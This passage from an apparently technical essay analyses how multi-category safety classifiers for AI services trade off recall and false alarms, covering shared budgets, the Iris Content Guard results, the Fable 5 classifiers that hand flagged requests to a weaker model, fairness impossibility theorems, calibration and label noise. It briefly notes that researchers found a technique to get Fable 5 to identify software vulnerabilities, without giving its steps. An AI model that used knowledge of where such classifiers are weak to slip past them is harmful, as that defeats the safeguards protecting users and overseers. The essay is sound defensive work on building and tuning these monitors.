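with the constant $c$ chosen to use up the budget. For separations of 3 and 2 with equal weights, this formula gives 0.52% and 0.48%, so the even split is almost optimal. For separations of 5 and 4, it gives the harder category 0.77%, which raises that category's recall from 92% to 94% and lowers the other's from 99.2% to 98.5%.

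For a very hard category, the formula has the opposite effect. With separations of 3 and 1, the best split allows false alarms on 0.9% of harmless items for the easier category and 0.1% for the harder one, giving recalls of 74% and 2%. An even split would give 66% and 6%. Extra false alarms add so little recall in the hard category that an operator who maximises the total catches almost none of its harmful items. Per-category targets exist to prevent that, and the operator can enforce them by raising the category's weight. If a missed item in the harder category counts five times as much in the example with separations of 3 and 2, the best split becomes 0.15% for the easier category and 0.85% for the harder one, with recalls of 52% and 35%.

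Favouring one category among many lowers recall only slightly in each of the others. With 14 categories, all with a separation of 3, and a shared false-alarm limit of 1%, an even split gives each category a recall of 43%. Giving one category five times the share of each of the others raises its recall to 59% and lowers the other 13 to 40%. Wasserman and Roeder prove a related result about mistakes in setting the weights. When only a few tests get a much larger share, choosing the right ones brings a large gain, and the loss from choosing the wrong ones is very small. An operator can therefore favour chemical weapons without knowing every ROC curve precisely, though the small losses in the other 13 categories add up to more than the gain in the favoured one.

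### Why no blocking rule is best for every category

So far, each category has had its own flag, and the service has blocked anything flagged. A designer could instead train the classifier to make the blocking decision directly. That would not necessarily remove the conflict between categories, for a reason known from hypothesis testing.

Blocking a text can be treated as rejecting the null hypothesis that it is harmless, with each harm category as an alternative hypothesis. The test's size is its false-positive rate, and its power against a category is its recall on that category. Against a single alternative, the most powerful test of a given size blocks the texts with the highest likelihood ratios. A test is uniformly most powerful if no other test of the same size has higher power against any alternative. *Optimal Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Social Choice* (2020) notes that the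 most powerful test can differ from one alternative to another, in which case no uniformly most powerful test exists.

Suppose 1% of harmless traffic is coursework questions about toxic gases, another 1% is questions about painkiller doses, and the rest looks nothing like a harmful request. Forty percent of the people seeking chemical weapons state their purpose openly, and the other 60% send text identical to the students' questions. Half of the people planning to hurt themselves state their purpose openly, and the other half send text identical to the ordinary painkiller questions. The service is allowed to block up to 1% of harmless traffic.

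| Ambiguous texts blocked | Weapons requests caught | Self-harm requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| All coursework questions | 100% | 50% |
| All dose questions | 40% | 100% |
| Half of each | 70% | 75% |

A classifier for either category alone could catch every harmful request within the limit on false alarms, but no classifier can do so for both. A larger network or more training data would not help, because the harmful and harmless texts are identical. A second flag would not help either if both flags lead to a block. The operator would have to raise the limit to 2%, give the classifier more information, such as the earlier conversation, or respond to some flags without blocking.

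The conflict would disappear if both groups disguised their requests as the same coursework questions, since blocking those questions would catch everyone. More generally, one rule can be best for every category at every budget if texts rank in the same order of suspicion for all categories. *Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework* (2025) describes a standard version of this condition, the monotone likelihood ratio property. It requires a single number, calculated from the observation, that is higher when the evidence more strongly favours the larger of any two possible values of the unknown quantity. The best test then compares that number with a threshold. Mild and severe threats might come close to satisfying such a condition, since wording that suggests one also tends to suggest the other. Chemical weapons and self-harm probably do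 not, because a question about lethal doses can be strong evidence of one and weak evidence of the other.

When no single rule is best, the operator has to choose among rules on the Pareto front. A rule that blocks texts with a high weighted sum of likelihood ratios,

$$\sum_k w_k \frac{f_k(x)}{f_0(x)} > \lambda ,$$

catches the most harm for the chosen weights. Many systems instead block a text when its highest category score passes a cutoff. *On likelihood ratio tests* compares averaging the likelihood ratios of two alternatives with taking the larger one. Under certain symmetry conditions, the average is at least as powerful against both alternatives. Taking the maximum can therefore waste some of the budget. A text with scores of 0.3 for fraud, privacy and illegal activities has a maximum of 0.3, the same as a text with 0.3 for fraud and zero for everything else, although the first is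 more likely to violate something if its three scores reflect partly separate risks.

### Iris Content Guard at a 5% limit

Detection figures for many categories under one false-alarm limit are rare, but Ovalle and colleagues report them for their classifier, Iris Content Guard. With one cutoff on the highest of its 14 scores, set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, the classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests. With a cutoff set the same way for responses, it caught 93.2% of harmful responses. In the table, "any score" counts an item as caught if any category's score passes the cutoff, and "own score" counts it only if the score for its labelled category passes.

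| Category | Requests, any score | Requests, own score | Responses, any score | Responses, own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 81.5% | 81.5% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Chemical weapons | 61.1% | 59.2% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| Child safety (non-sexual) | 73.3% | 68.9% | 94.9% | 88.6% |
| Coercive control (grooming) | 88.3% | 82.5% | 89.5% | 88.4% |
| Cyber offense | 76.3% | 75.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
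| Fraud | 87.5% | 84.1% | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Hate and harassment | 85.0% | 83.2% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Illegal activities | 76.4% | 66.4% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| Privacy | 86.6% | 86.6% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 76.6% | 74.5% | 95.8% | 93.8% |
| Self-harm | 75.3% | 74.2% | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Sex crimes | 73.6% | 72.4% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Sexual content | 86.5% | 74.0% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
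| Violence | 77.1% | 76.0% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| All | 78.6% | 75.3% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The results for responses fit the pattern in the normal example, where better separation makes the limit matter less. Doubling the limit from 5% to 10% raises recall by ten points for requests but only by about four for responses, from 93.2% to 97.5%. The gap between the best and worst categories is also smaller for responses, at 14 points compared with 27 for requests. At the 5% limit, recall reaches 85% in every category for responses, but in only five of the 14 categories for requests.

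The columns also show that sharing a blocking decision can help catch more harmful requests. The correct category's score alone catches 1,114, and the other scores catch 48 more. Eleven of those 48 are requests about illegal activities, which overlap with fraud, and 12 are sexual requests, which overlap with sex crimes. If an operator made the fraud flag harder to trigger to reduce false alarms, recall for illegal activities could fall too.

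Chemical weapons requests have the lowest recall, but this alone does not prove that other categories are using up the shared allowance of false alarms. Ovalle and colleagues ran seven other models at the same 5% limit, and the best caught 103 of the 157 requests (65.6%), compared with 96 for Iris. A difference of seven requests could easily be due to chance. Perhaps many of the prompts do not show a dangerous purpose. The test also deliberately includes gray-area requests, both harmful and harmless, so its harmless requests are probably harder to classify than most live traffic, and the same cutoff might flag fewer than 5% of harmless requests in real use.

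### What separate thresholds could change

If an operator gave each Iris score its own cutoff, lowering the one for chemical weapons and raising some of the others would let the chemical weapons score account for more of the allowed false alarms. To see the downside of that change, the operator would need to know which scores caused the current false alarms, of which there were at most 85 among the 1,716 safe requests.

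Suppose the chemical weapons score caused 10 of the 85 false alarms, each false alarm came from only one score, and the scores followed bell curves as in the earlier example. Raising that score's recall from 59% to 80% would then take about 48 false alarms, leaving 37 for the other 13 categories instead of 75. If the chemical weapons score caused many more of the false alarms to begin with, the same improvement would take more than the 85 allowed.

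Whether separate cutoffs could also increase the total number of harmful requests caught depends on what the scores mean. Suppose each score $p_k$ is the true probability that the text belongs to category $k$, and the only other possibility is that the text is harmless. Then

$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \frac{\pi_k\, f_k(x)}{\pi_0\, f_0(x)} ,$$

where $\pi_k$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of category $k$ and harmless text in the traffic. A common cutoff on $p_k$ is therefore a common cutoff on the likelihood ratio weighted by the category's share, which is the rule for the best split when every missed item counts equally. Separate cutoffs could then improve chemical weapons only by reducing the total. If the fraud score runs too high and the weapons score too low, however, separate cutoffs could correct the mismatch and raise the total as well. The Iris scores may well contain such mismatches, because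 the training data left many category labels blank and had a different mix of categories from any particular operator's traffic.

Changing thresholds can't improve the order in which a score ranks texts. If the chemical weapons score places a harmless coursework question above a real weapons request, any cutoff that catches the request also flags the question. Fixing this requires a better score or more information about the conversation. Separate thresholds also leave the overall limit on false alarms in place, so they only let the operator choose a point on the existing front.

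### Actions milder than a block

The limit on wrongful blocks exists because blocks are costly to users. If a milder response costs less, the operator can afford more false alarms. Let $c_k$ be the cost to a harmless user of whatever happens when category $k$'s flag goes up, and let $C$ be the total cost the operator will accept per harmless item. The budget becomes

$$\sum_k c_k u_k \le C ,$$

and the best split equalises $w_k R'_k(u_k)/c_k$. If a milder action costs one-fifth as much as a block, a 1% budget stretches to 5%. Split evenly in the example with separations of 3 and 2, it raises the recalls from 66% and 28% to 85% and 52%. This improvement is real only if the milder action also prevents the harm. If it prevents half as much harm as a block, each request caught is worth half as much.

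Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose such an action when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Separate classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the system informs the user. Anthropic considers this far better for users than a refusal. It tuned the classifiers cautiously and reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of them. That figure covers all the areas together, so it resembles the shared total $U$ more than any one category's rate. It counts sessions and includes harmful requests, so it isn't comparable with the 5% limit in the Iris test.

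Switching to a weaker model suits categories in which the harm depends on what the model can do. For example, it is safer to pass a request for a dangerous virus design to a model that cannot produce one. Switching would do much less about hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, since a weaker model can write those fluently. A service that covers all these categories would still need refusals or some other action for some of them, and those categories would still share whatever limit the operator sets on refusals.

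Even with the milder action, more sensitive detection increased false alarms. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an improved cyber classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This trade-off is within cybersecurity. It extends to biology only if the company also limits the total number of sessions that switch models, because the extra cyber flags then allow fewer biology flags.

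The biology classifier later moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained version reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in testing, while still generally catching harmful requests and research requests that could serve either good or bad purposes. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in more detail, collected expert comments, and produced new training data. Part of the reduction may therefore come from a narrower definition of what to catch, and part from better separation of the same content. Without miss rates from before and after the change, it is hard to tell how much the ROC curve improved. Virology, toxicology and molecular design requests still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

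Anthropic also planned to let selected biology researchers use Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards, while keeping the cyber safeguards on. Knowing who is asking adds information that the text lacks. The biology flag would no longer cause false alarms for these researchers, so the cyber flag could cause more of them without exceeding a shared limit.

Human review is another alternative to blocking, and Ovalle and colleagues suggest setting different thresholds and review actions for different kinds of harm. If a reviewer clears a harmless conversation, the user may experience only a delay, or no effect at all if the review happens afterwards. The shared limit is then the reviewers' time. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1% are harmful, and Iris performs as it did in the test. The 5% setting would send about 7,900 harmful and 49,500 harmless requests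 to review. At one minute each, that is about 956 hours of work, or 120 eight-hour shifts. Correct flags also take time to review, so a category with a lot of real harm can leave too little time for the others even if all its flags are correct.

Content moderation on social media already has this problem. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a review system that ranks the posts in each of several queues by their estimated audience, severity and review time, and matches reviewers to queues partly by skills such as language. *QUEST* (2021) found that using reviewers well in such a system depends on the thresholds for all markets and queues together, so it presents a simulator for comparing different settings.

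An operator can remove the conflict between two categories by giving each its own action and its own limit on false alarms. If weapons flags lead to a block and fraud flags lead to a review, the operator can allow more false alarms for fraud without having to allow fewer wrongful blocks for weapons. The conflict returns if the weapons team uses the fraud team's reviewers to check its blocks.

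## Equal error rates, precision and the fairness impossibility theorems

Categories can also conflict because an operator wants the classifier to perform equally well on all of them. The best-known proofs that such equality is impossible come from algorithmic fairness, where researchers study whether a risk score treats different groups of people alike. Whether these proofs limit a safety classifier depends on which measure of performance the operator wants to equalise.

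### A dispute about risk scores

Some US courts use COMPAS, a program that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating had the same precision for both groups, meaning that about the same share of black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend.

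Both claims were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explained why. In data on 6,150 defendants from one Florida county, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When base rates differ like this, a rating with equal precision in both groups must differ between them in FPR, FNR or both.

### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

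A related theorem covers scores as well as yes/no ratings. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider a score between 0 and 1 and two groups of people, some of whom are "positive" (they will reoffend, or they carry a disease). They ask for three things:

- Calibration within each group: of the people in a group who get a score of 0.3, 30% are positive.
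- Balance for the positive class: positive people have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: negative people have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equal FNR and equal FPR to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that all three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information predicts every outcome perfectly.

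The proof needs only averages. Let $p_t$ be the base rate in group $t$, $y$ the average score of positive people and $x$ the average score of negative people. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate, so

$$(1-p_t)\,x + p_t\,y = p_t, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\,(1-y).$$

Balance requires the same $x$ and $y$ in both groups. If the base rates differ, so do the two fractions, and the equation can hold for both groups only if prediction is perfect ($y = 1$ and $x = 0$). For example, if reoffenders had an average calibrated score of 0.6 in both groups, the COMPAS base rates would give non-reoffenders an average of 0.42 among black defendants and 0.26 among white defendants. More data or a larger model can reduce this gap by raising $y$, but can't close it while any uncertainty remains.

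Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If the three conditions hold within a relative error of $\varepsilon$, then either the base rates differ by at most $f(\varepsilon)$, or positive people have an average score of at least $1-f(\varepsilon)$ in both groups, where

$$f(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\max\!\left(1,\; 3\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\tfrac34\right).$$

This version is weak when both base rates are small, because it subtracts one from the other. Base rates of 1% and 0.01% differ by less than one percentage point, and a tolerance of 10% allows a difference of $f(0.1) = 0.54$, so the theorem counts them as "approximately equal" and places no restriction on the scores. The equation above is much stricter. If the scores are exactly calibrated and the balance conditions hold within 10%, positive items must average at least 0.989 in the more common group and about 0.9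 in the rarer one, which is close to perfect prediction.

### The precision identity

Chouldechova's result follows from an identity that applies to any yes/no classifier. Let $p$ be a category's base rate. The classifier correctly flags a share $p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ of all texts and wrongly flags a share $(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}$. The ratio of wrong to correct flags is therefore

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}{p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})} = \frac{1-\mathrm{precision}}{\mathrm{precision}} .$$

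Solving for the false-positive rate gives

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{precision}}{\mathrm{precision}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

If two groups have equal precision and equal FNR, the ratio of their FPRs must equal the ratio of their odds, $p/(1-p)$. For COMPAS that ratio is 1.6, and the lower FNR that ProPublica found among black defendants widens the gap. This result has one exception that the theorem about scores lacks, which is a classifier with no false positives, because its precision is 100% at any base rate even if it misses some positive cases.

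The effect is far larger for harm categories, whose base rates can differ by a factor of 100. Suppose 1% of a service's texts are fraud and 0.01% are requests for biological weapons, and the classifier has an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1% for both. In a million texts, it would produce these counts:

| | Fraud | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the category | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 9,000 | 90 |
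| Missed | 1,000 | 10 |
| Wrongly flagged | 990 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 90% | 8% |

The classifier detects both kinds of text equally well, but nine in ten of its fraud flags are correct, compared with only one in twelve of its weapons flags. Catching the ten weapons requests it misses would raise weapons precision only to 9%. To match the 90% precision for fraud at the same FNR, the operator needs a weapons FPR of about 0.001%, or ten wrong flags per million texts. The operator could also equalise precision by letting the fraud FPR rise to 10%, but this would produce 100,000 wrong fraud flags with no benefit to anyone.

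Reaching an FPR of 0.001% without raising the FNR requires a much better classifier. If the scores follow the bell curves of the earlier examples, a separation of 4.4 between the two centres gives an FNR of 10% at an FPR of 0.1%. Keeping that FNR at an FPR of 0.001% takes a separation of 5.5. If the operator only raises the threshold, the FNR rises to 46%, and precision still reaches only 84%.

*Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that a classifier can have equal FNR and equal precision across groups of people as long as its FPR may vary. For harm categories, this means an operator can have the same FNR and the same precision in every category if the rare categories have much lower FPRs.

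Base rates of 0.01% occur in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and describes such conversations as hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

Tests on real traffic also show how much precision depends on the mix of texts. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polish classifier that scores hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm independently. The smaller model has a precision of 98.5% on a benchmark where 97% of the prompts concern crime, but 77.65% on real user prompts, with a reported FPR of 0.63%. On the same real prompts, a rival classifier, HerBERT-PL-Guard, has a precision of 31.55% and an FPR of 4.70%. With 3,000 prompts in the test set, these rates are consistent with 66 correct and 19 wrong flags for Bielik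 Guard, and 65 correct and 141 wrong flags for the rival. The two seem to have caught almost the same amount of harm, so nearly all of the difference in precision comes from false alarms.

An earlier version of Bielik Guard flagged too much content as crime. Wróbel and colleagues corrected the crime threshold, which raised precision on real prompts from 67% to 78% but lowered recall on the crime benchmark from 70% to 56%. This trade-off was within one category and did not require changing the thresholds for the other four.

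### From groups of people to harm categories

In the fairness theorems, each person belongs to one group, and the score predicts the same outcome for everyone. Harm categories are instead the outcomes a classifier predicts, but the theorems still apply if each pair of a text and a category counts as a separate case. The category then takes the place of the group, and the outcome is whether the text belongs to that category. A million texts and two categories, for example, give two million cases. The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues allows the available information to reveal a person's group, so it still holds when the classifier can use the category to set the score.

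The proof still holds when categories overlap, because it compares averages calculated separately for each category. The precision identity also holds, because it uses the counts for only one category. A hateful threat counts as a positive case in both hate speech and threats. An imperfect classifier therefore cannot have both calibrated scores and balanced average scores across fraud and biological weapons when their base rates differ.

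The reason for wanting equal error rates carries over less easily to harm categories. Black and white defendants are different people, so a higher FPR for one group puts its innocent members at a disadvantage. But fraud and weapons flags run on the same harmless texts, so a fraud FPR ten times the weapons FPR doesn't by itself make one harmless user worse off than another. Users care more about how often any flag interrupts them, which depends on the shared limit on false alarms.

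A category's false alarms can fall mainly on particular people, which is the problem the fairness theorems originally addressed. For example, a hate speech flag might be wrong more often about texts in one dialect. The theorems then apply in their original form within that single category, with the speakers of different dialects as the groups. An operator could meet the overall FPR limit for hate speech and still treat speakers of one dialect much worse.

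The case for equal false negative rates is stronger, since the victims of different harms could each claim equal protection. But equal rates would prevent operators from setting a lower rate for harms where a miss is most dangerous.

### Upper limits and precision targets

An operator can set upper limits on each category's error rates without requiring the rates to be equal across categories. If the limits are an FNR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1% in each category, the classifier in the table above is acceptable, with a precision of 90% for fraud and 8% for weapons. If a better fraud detector then lowers the fraud FNR to 2%, the error rates become unequal, but both categories still meet their limits. The impossibility theorems therefore give no reason to expect that improving one category must worsen another.

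The precision identity still limits each category. Once the operator chooses an FNR and a precision, the base rate determines the FPR. With a precision of 50% and an FNR of 10%, the FPR can be at most 0.9% when the base rate is 1%, but only 0.009% when the base rate is 0.01%. A minimum precision is therefore an FPR limit that gets stricter as the category gets rarer. The weapons flag's ability to meet its limit depends only on the ROC curve for weapons, because flags with separate limits do not restrict each other.

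If an operator sets the same minimum precision for every category, the common categories may pass while the rare ones fail. The rare ones would fail even if each had its own classifier with the same ROC curve, so their failure does not show that a shared classifier is sacrificing them to the common ones. Without a more informative input or a better model, the operator has to accept more misses or lower precision in the rare categories.

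### Calibration and a common cutoff

Calibration lets an operator read a score as a probability and weigh the harm of a false alarm against that of a miss. Many models are badly calibrated. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. All six were overconfident, meaning they were right less often than their confidence implied.

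A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant fitted on labelled data. In Hu's tests this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It did not change the order of the scores, so it could not improve the ROC curve, and it did not change any decision at a cutoff of 0.5. Good calibration does not ensure a low miss rate. Among the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the smallest calibration error before correction, but it missed 54% of the harmful items.

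Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a score of 0.9 is accurate on a test set where half the texts belong to the category. If the base rate in live traffic is 0.01% and the texts inside and outside the category are otherwise similar, a text with that score has only about a 0.09% chance of belonging to the category. Thresholds fitted on an unusual mix of texts can therefore be badly wrong. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, fitted the thresholds of another Polish classifier on the benchmark that consists almost entirely of crime prompts. Because the benchmark contained almost no safe texts, wrongly flagging them barely affected the results, and the fitted crime threshold was so low that the classifier flagged every safe text as crime. Refitting on a balanced set fixed this but lowered recall on the difficult crime prompts.

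Calibrated scores can still produce unequal false negative rates (FNRs) when all categories share a cutoff. If 1% of texts are fraud, a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 flags a text as fraud when texts like it are at least 99 times as common among fraud as among other texts. For biological weapons, with a base rate of 0.01%, the factor is 9,999. If the scores before calibration follow bell curves whose means are 4.4 standard deviations apart in both categories, the classifier misses 13% of the fraud and 47% of the weapons requests. Setting a separate cutoff for each category can make the FNRs equal.

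Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that calibrated scores and equal error rates can sometimes coexist with a common cutoff. Calibration applies only to the scores, and equal FNR and FPR apply only to the yes/no decisions. Both can hold exactly when some decision rule with equal error rates has, within each group, precision at or above the cutoff and a share of positives among unflagged cases below it.

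The classifier in the table satisfies these conditions at a cutoff of 8%. It can give flagged texts a score of 0.90 for fraud and 0.083 for weapons, and unflagged texts a score of about 0.001 for fraud and 0.00001 for weapons. All four scores are calibrated, the cutoff separates flagged from unflagged texts in both categories, and the error rates are equal. A cutoff of 8% makes sense for an operator who considers a miss about 11 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who considers them equally bad would need a cutoff of 50%. At that cutoff, an FNR of 10% would require an FPR of at most 0.009% in both categories.

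Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS and removed the difference in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. Better information makes their conditions easier to meet because it raises the ROC curves. But precision remains unequal, as the identity requires, and equalising the error rates generally makes decisions less accurate than they could be. An operator with separate limits would have no need to accept that loss of accuracy.

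### Near-equality

Few people need error rates to match exactly. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) counts the combinations of FNR, FPR and precision that two groups can have if these rates may differ slightly. The search rounded every rate to a whole percentage point and covered base rates from 1% to 99%. Raising the permitted difference from zero to ten points increased the number of combinations from 3,640 to 199,314. With a permitted difference of five points, combinations were plentiful when the groups' base rates differed by less than 20 points, and most common when both base rates were near 50%.

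Bell and colleagues searched five real datasets for sets of cases that a classifier could select while keeping all three rates nearly equal. For a geography exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 4.2% for female and 6.3% for male students, they found such sets at every selection size. For the Ukrainian language exam, with base rates of 4.3% and 10.7%, they found none. Their search used the true outcomes, so a classifier with only the information available beforehand might not be able to find these sets.

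A tolerance in percentage points is too loose for rare harm categories. Suppose the operator lets each rate differ by up to five points between categories, and the fraud flag has an FNR of 10%, an FPR of 0.1% and a precision of 90%. A weapons flag with the same FNR and a precision of 85% needs an FPR of 0.0016%. The two FPRs differ by only a tenth of a point, but the fraud flag's is about 60 times higher. Both flags are within the tolerance, so the impossibility theorem no longer constrains the operator, but the weapons flag is no easier to build.

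In *Embracing Contradiction*, Dai and Xiao (2025) argue that developers should keep conflicting metrics and define how much inconsistency between them is acceptable. For categories with very different base rates, this tolerance would make more sense as a ratio. An operator might allow one category's FPR to be at most twice another's, but the metrics would then conflict again.

### Longer lists of criteria

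Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if two groups' data differ, satisfying a finite list of fairness criteria, however long, cannot guarantee that the groups are treated alike in every respect. The proof represents the difference between the groups as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion checks one direction in that space, so the groups can still differ in a direction that no criterion on the list checks. If the criteria cover every direction, the classical impossibility theorems reappear.

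This result matters little for a list of per-category limits, because fraud and weapons requests obviously differ and the list is not meant to certify otherwise. It is more relevant to groups of users within a category. A hate speech flag that passes tests for five dialects could still perform badly for a sixth, or for one of the five on a topic the tests left out.

Matsui Smola and Smola also calculate how much unfairness a useful classifier must allow. For yes/no decisions, their bound is

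$$|\mathrm{recall}-\mathrm{FPR}| \;\le\; \frac{\text{gap in flagging rates} + \text{larger gap in recall or FPR}}{\text{gap in base rates}} .$$

In the example with fraud and weapons, recall minus FPR is 0.899 and the base rates differ by 0.99 percentage points. Since recall and FPR are equal in the two categories, the flagging rates must differ by the product of these two figures, which is 0.89 points. The classifier flags 1.00% of all texts as fraud and 0.11% as weapons requests. Such a gap would be expected from a working classifier when one kind of harm is more common than the other, although a gap in flagging rates between groups of people can be a serious complaint.

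### When behaviour responds to the classifier

The impossibility theorems treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) instead models people who choose whether to follow a rule based on how the classifier is likely to treat them. The method first equalises the error rates of two groups, partly by adding randomness to the decisions. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties attached to the decisions until the same share of each group follows the rule. Since both error rates and base rates are now equal, precision is equal too. However, if following the rule is systematically more burdensome for one group, this works only if the same decision has different consequences for the two groups.

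Applying this method to harm categories would be odd, because equalising the base rates in the example would require an operator to deter 99% of fraud requests or encourage more requests for weapons. The model also assumes that people anticipate the classifier's decision and can change what they do. Penn and Patty exclude past crimes and medical diagnoses for this reason, and a person in a suicidal crisis may not weigh the chance of a flag either. Fraudsters might, but many would probably reword their requests instead of giving up, which leaves the base rate unchanged and raises the FNR.

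Where deterrence works, it lowers precision. If fraud falls from 1% to 0.1% of texts while the false negative rate stays at 10% and the false positive rate at 0.1%, the fraud flag's precision drops from 90% to 47%. An operator with a fixed precision target of 90% would have to cut the false positive rate to a tenth, even though the service had become safer.

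## Label noise and unclear category definitions

A flag can miss its target even when it has its own limits and shares nothing with the other flags. The text may not show whether it belongs to the category, annotators may have labelled examples wrongly, or the policy may define the category's boundary vaguely. If the fraud flag meets its target and the harmful-advice flag misses, the cause may lie entirely within the harmful-advice category, but an operator could easily blame competition between the two.

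### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, wanted to explain why classifiers make more mistakes about some groups of people than others. They split each group's expected error into three parts, and the same arithmetic works for a harm category $k$:

$$\text{error}_k = N_k + B_k + V_k .$$

The noise $N_k$ comes from information missing from the input, so even the Bayes-optimal classifier has it. The bias $B_k$ arises when the model's average prediction over many possible training sets differs from the Bayes-optimal one, typically because the model is too small or too rigid. The variance $V_k$ arises because different training samples produce different models, and it usually shrinks as the sample grows.

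Suppose 90% of texts with a certain wording belong to the category, so the best decision is to flag them, and 80% of the models a developer might train do so. The bias is zero because most models make the best decision. The other 20% of models don't, which adds 20 percentage points of variance. The noise is 10%, but its weight is only $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$, because a model that departs from the best decision is right about the exceptional 10% of texts. The total error is $0.6 \times 10\% + 20\% = 26\%$, which matches a direct count of the mistakes, $80\% \times 10\% + 20\% \times 90\% = 26\%$. When most models make the wrong decision, variance is subtracted instead, because the models in the minority make the best decision.

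Variance can be large. Cooper, Lee and colleagues trained 101 models on resampled versions of the COMPAS data on reoffending (*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, 2023). For nearly a quarter of the test cases, two of these models were about as likely to disagree as to agree. But even when models agree, they may all be making the same mistake.

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men's and women's false-negative rates by 40%. Their fitted curves suggest that even unlimited data would leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false-negative rates and 8 in false-positive rates. By one estimate, the noise was 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, which may explain much of the remaining gap. When noise differs between groups, a model can equalise their expected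 errors only if it gets more information or makes worse predictions than the best possible.

An operator can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data. Separating noise from bias is much harder for inputs as complex as text, and Chen and colleagues point out that no estimate of noise is guaranteed to converge without further assumptions. Comparing two models is easier, because the noise is the same for both if they use the same input.

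### What sets the noise floor

Label noise is fixed only as long as the classifier's input and the category's definition stay the same. If the noise makes a category's error limits impossible to meet, the classifier will miss them regardless of how it performs on the other categories.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark with 12 hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry association. Under the benchmark's rules on specialised advice, a chatbot may give medical, legal, financial or electoral advice if it adds a disclaimer, and annotators ignore whether the advice is correct. A classifier that reads only the prompt can't apply this rule because it can't see the disclaimer.

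Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question about a child's fever medicine, and 300 of them get an answer without a disclaimer. A classifier that sees only the question has to flag about 90% of all 1,000 cases to miss no more than 10% of those 300, and about 630 of the flagged cases will have led to acceptable answers. This calculation doesn't involve other harm categories, such as fraud or weapons. A classifier that also reads the response can check for the disclaimer, which removes nearly all the noise.

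Some categories depend on facts outside the conversation. Under the AILuminate rules, a response is defamatory only if it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta's description of a guard model, says that judging defamation, intellectual property and elections may require current factual knowledge. If a text accuses a politician of committing a crime last week, training data collected before then cannot establish whether the accusation is true, but a search tool might.

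Vague definitions also create label noise. Suppose a policy prohibits threats without saying whether they count as violent or nonviolent crime, and annotators choose between the two at random. They will put about 100 of 200 threats in each category, and no classifier can predict which threats go where. If the operator adds a sentence assigning threats to violent crime, and the annotators follow it, this noise disappears without a better model or more context.

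### A category that failed at every model size

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues suspect that a poor definition caused the worst result in their study. They used Llama Guard 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, to label about 97,000 prompts in seven categories. They then distilled it by training much smaller models to reproduce its labels. The smallest neural networks had about 4 million parameters. They tested the models on 6,361 prompts whose labels came from other benchmarks rather than from Llama Guard.

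The table gives F1 on the 1,176 test prompts from AILuminate. The first two models are Llama Guard 3 in two sizes, and the other three learned from the larger one.

| Category | Prompts | 8 billion | 1 billion | 0.5 billion | 66 million | 22 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
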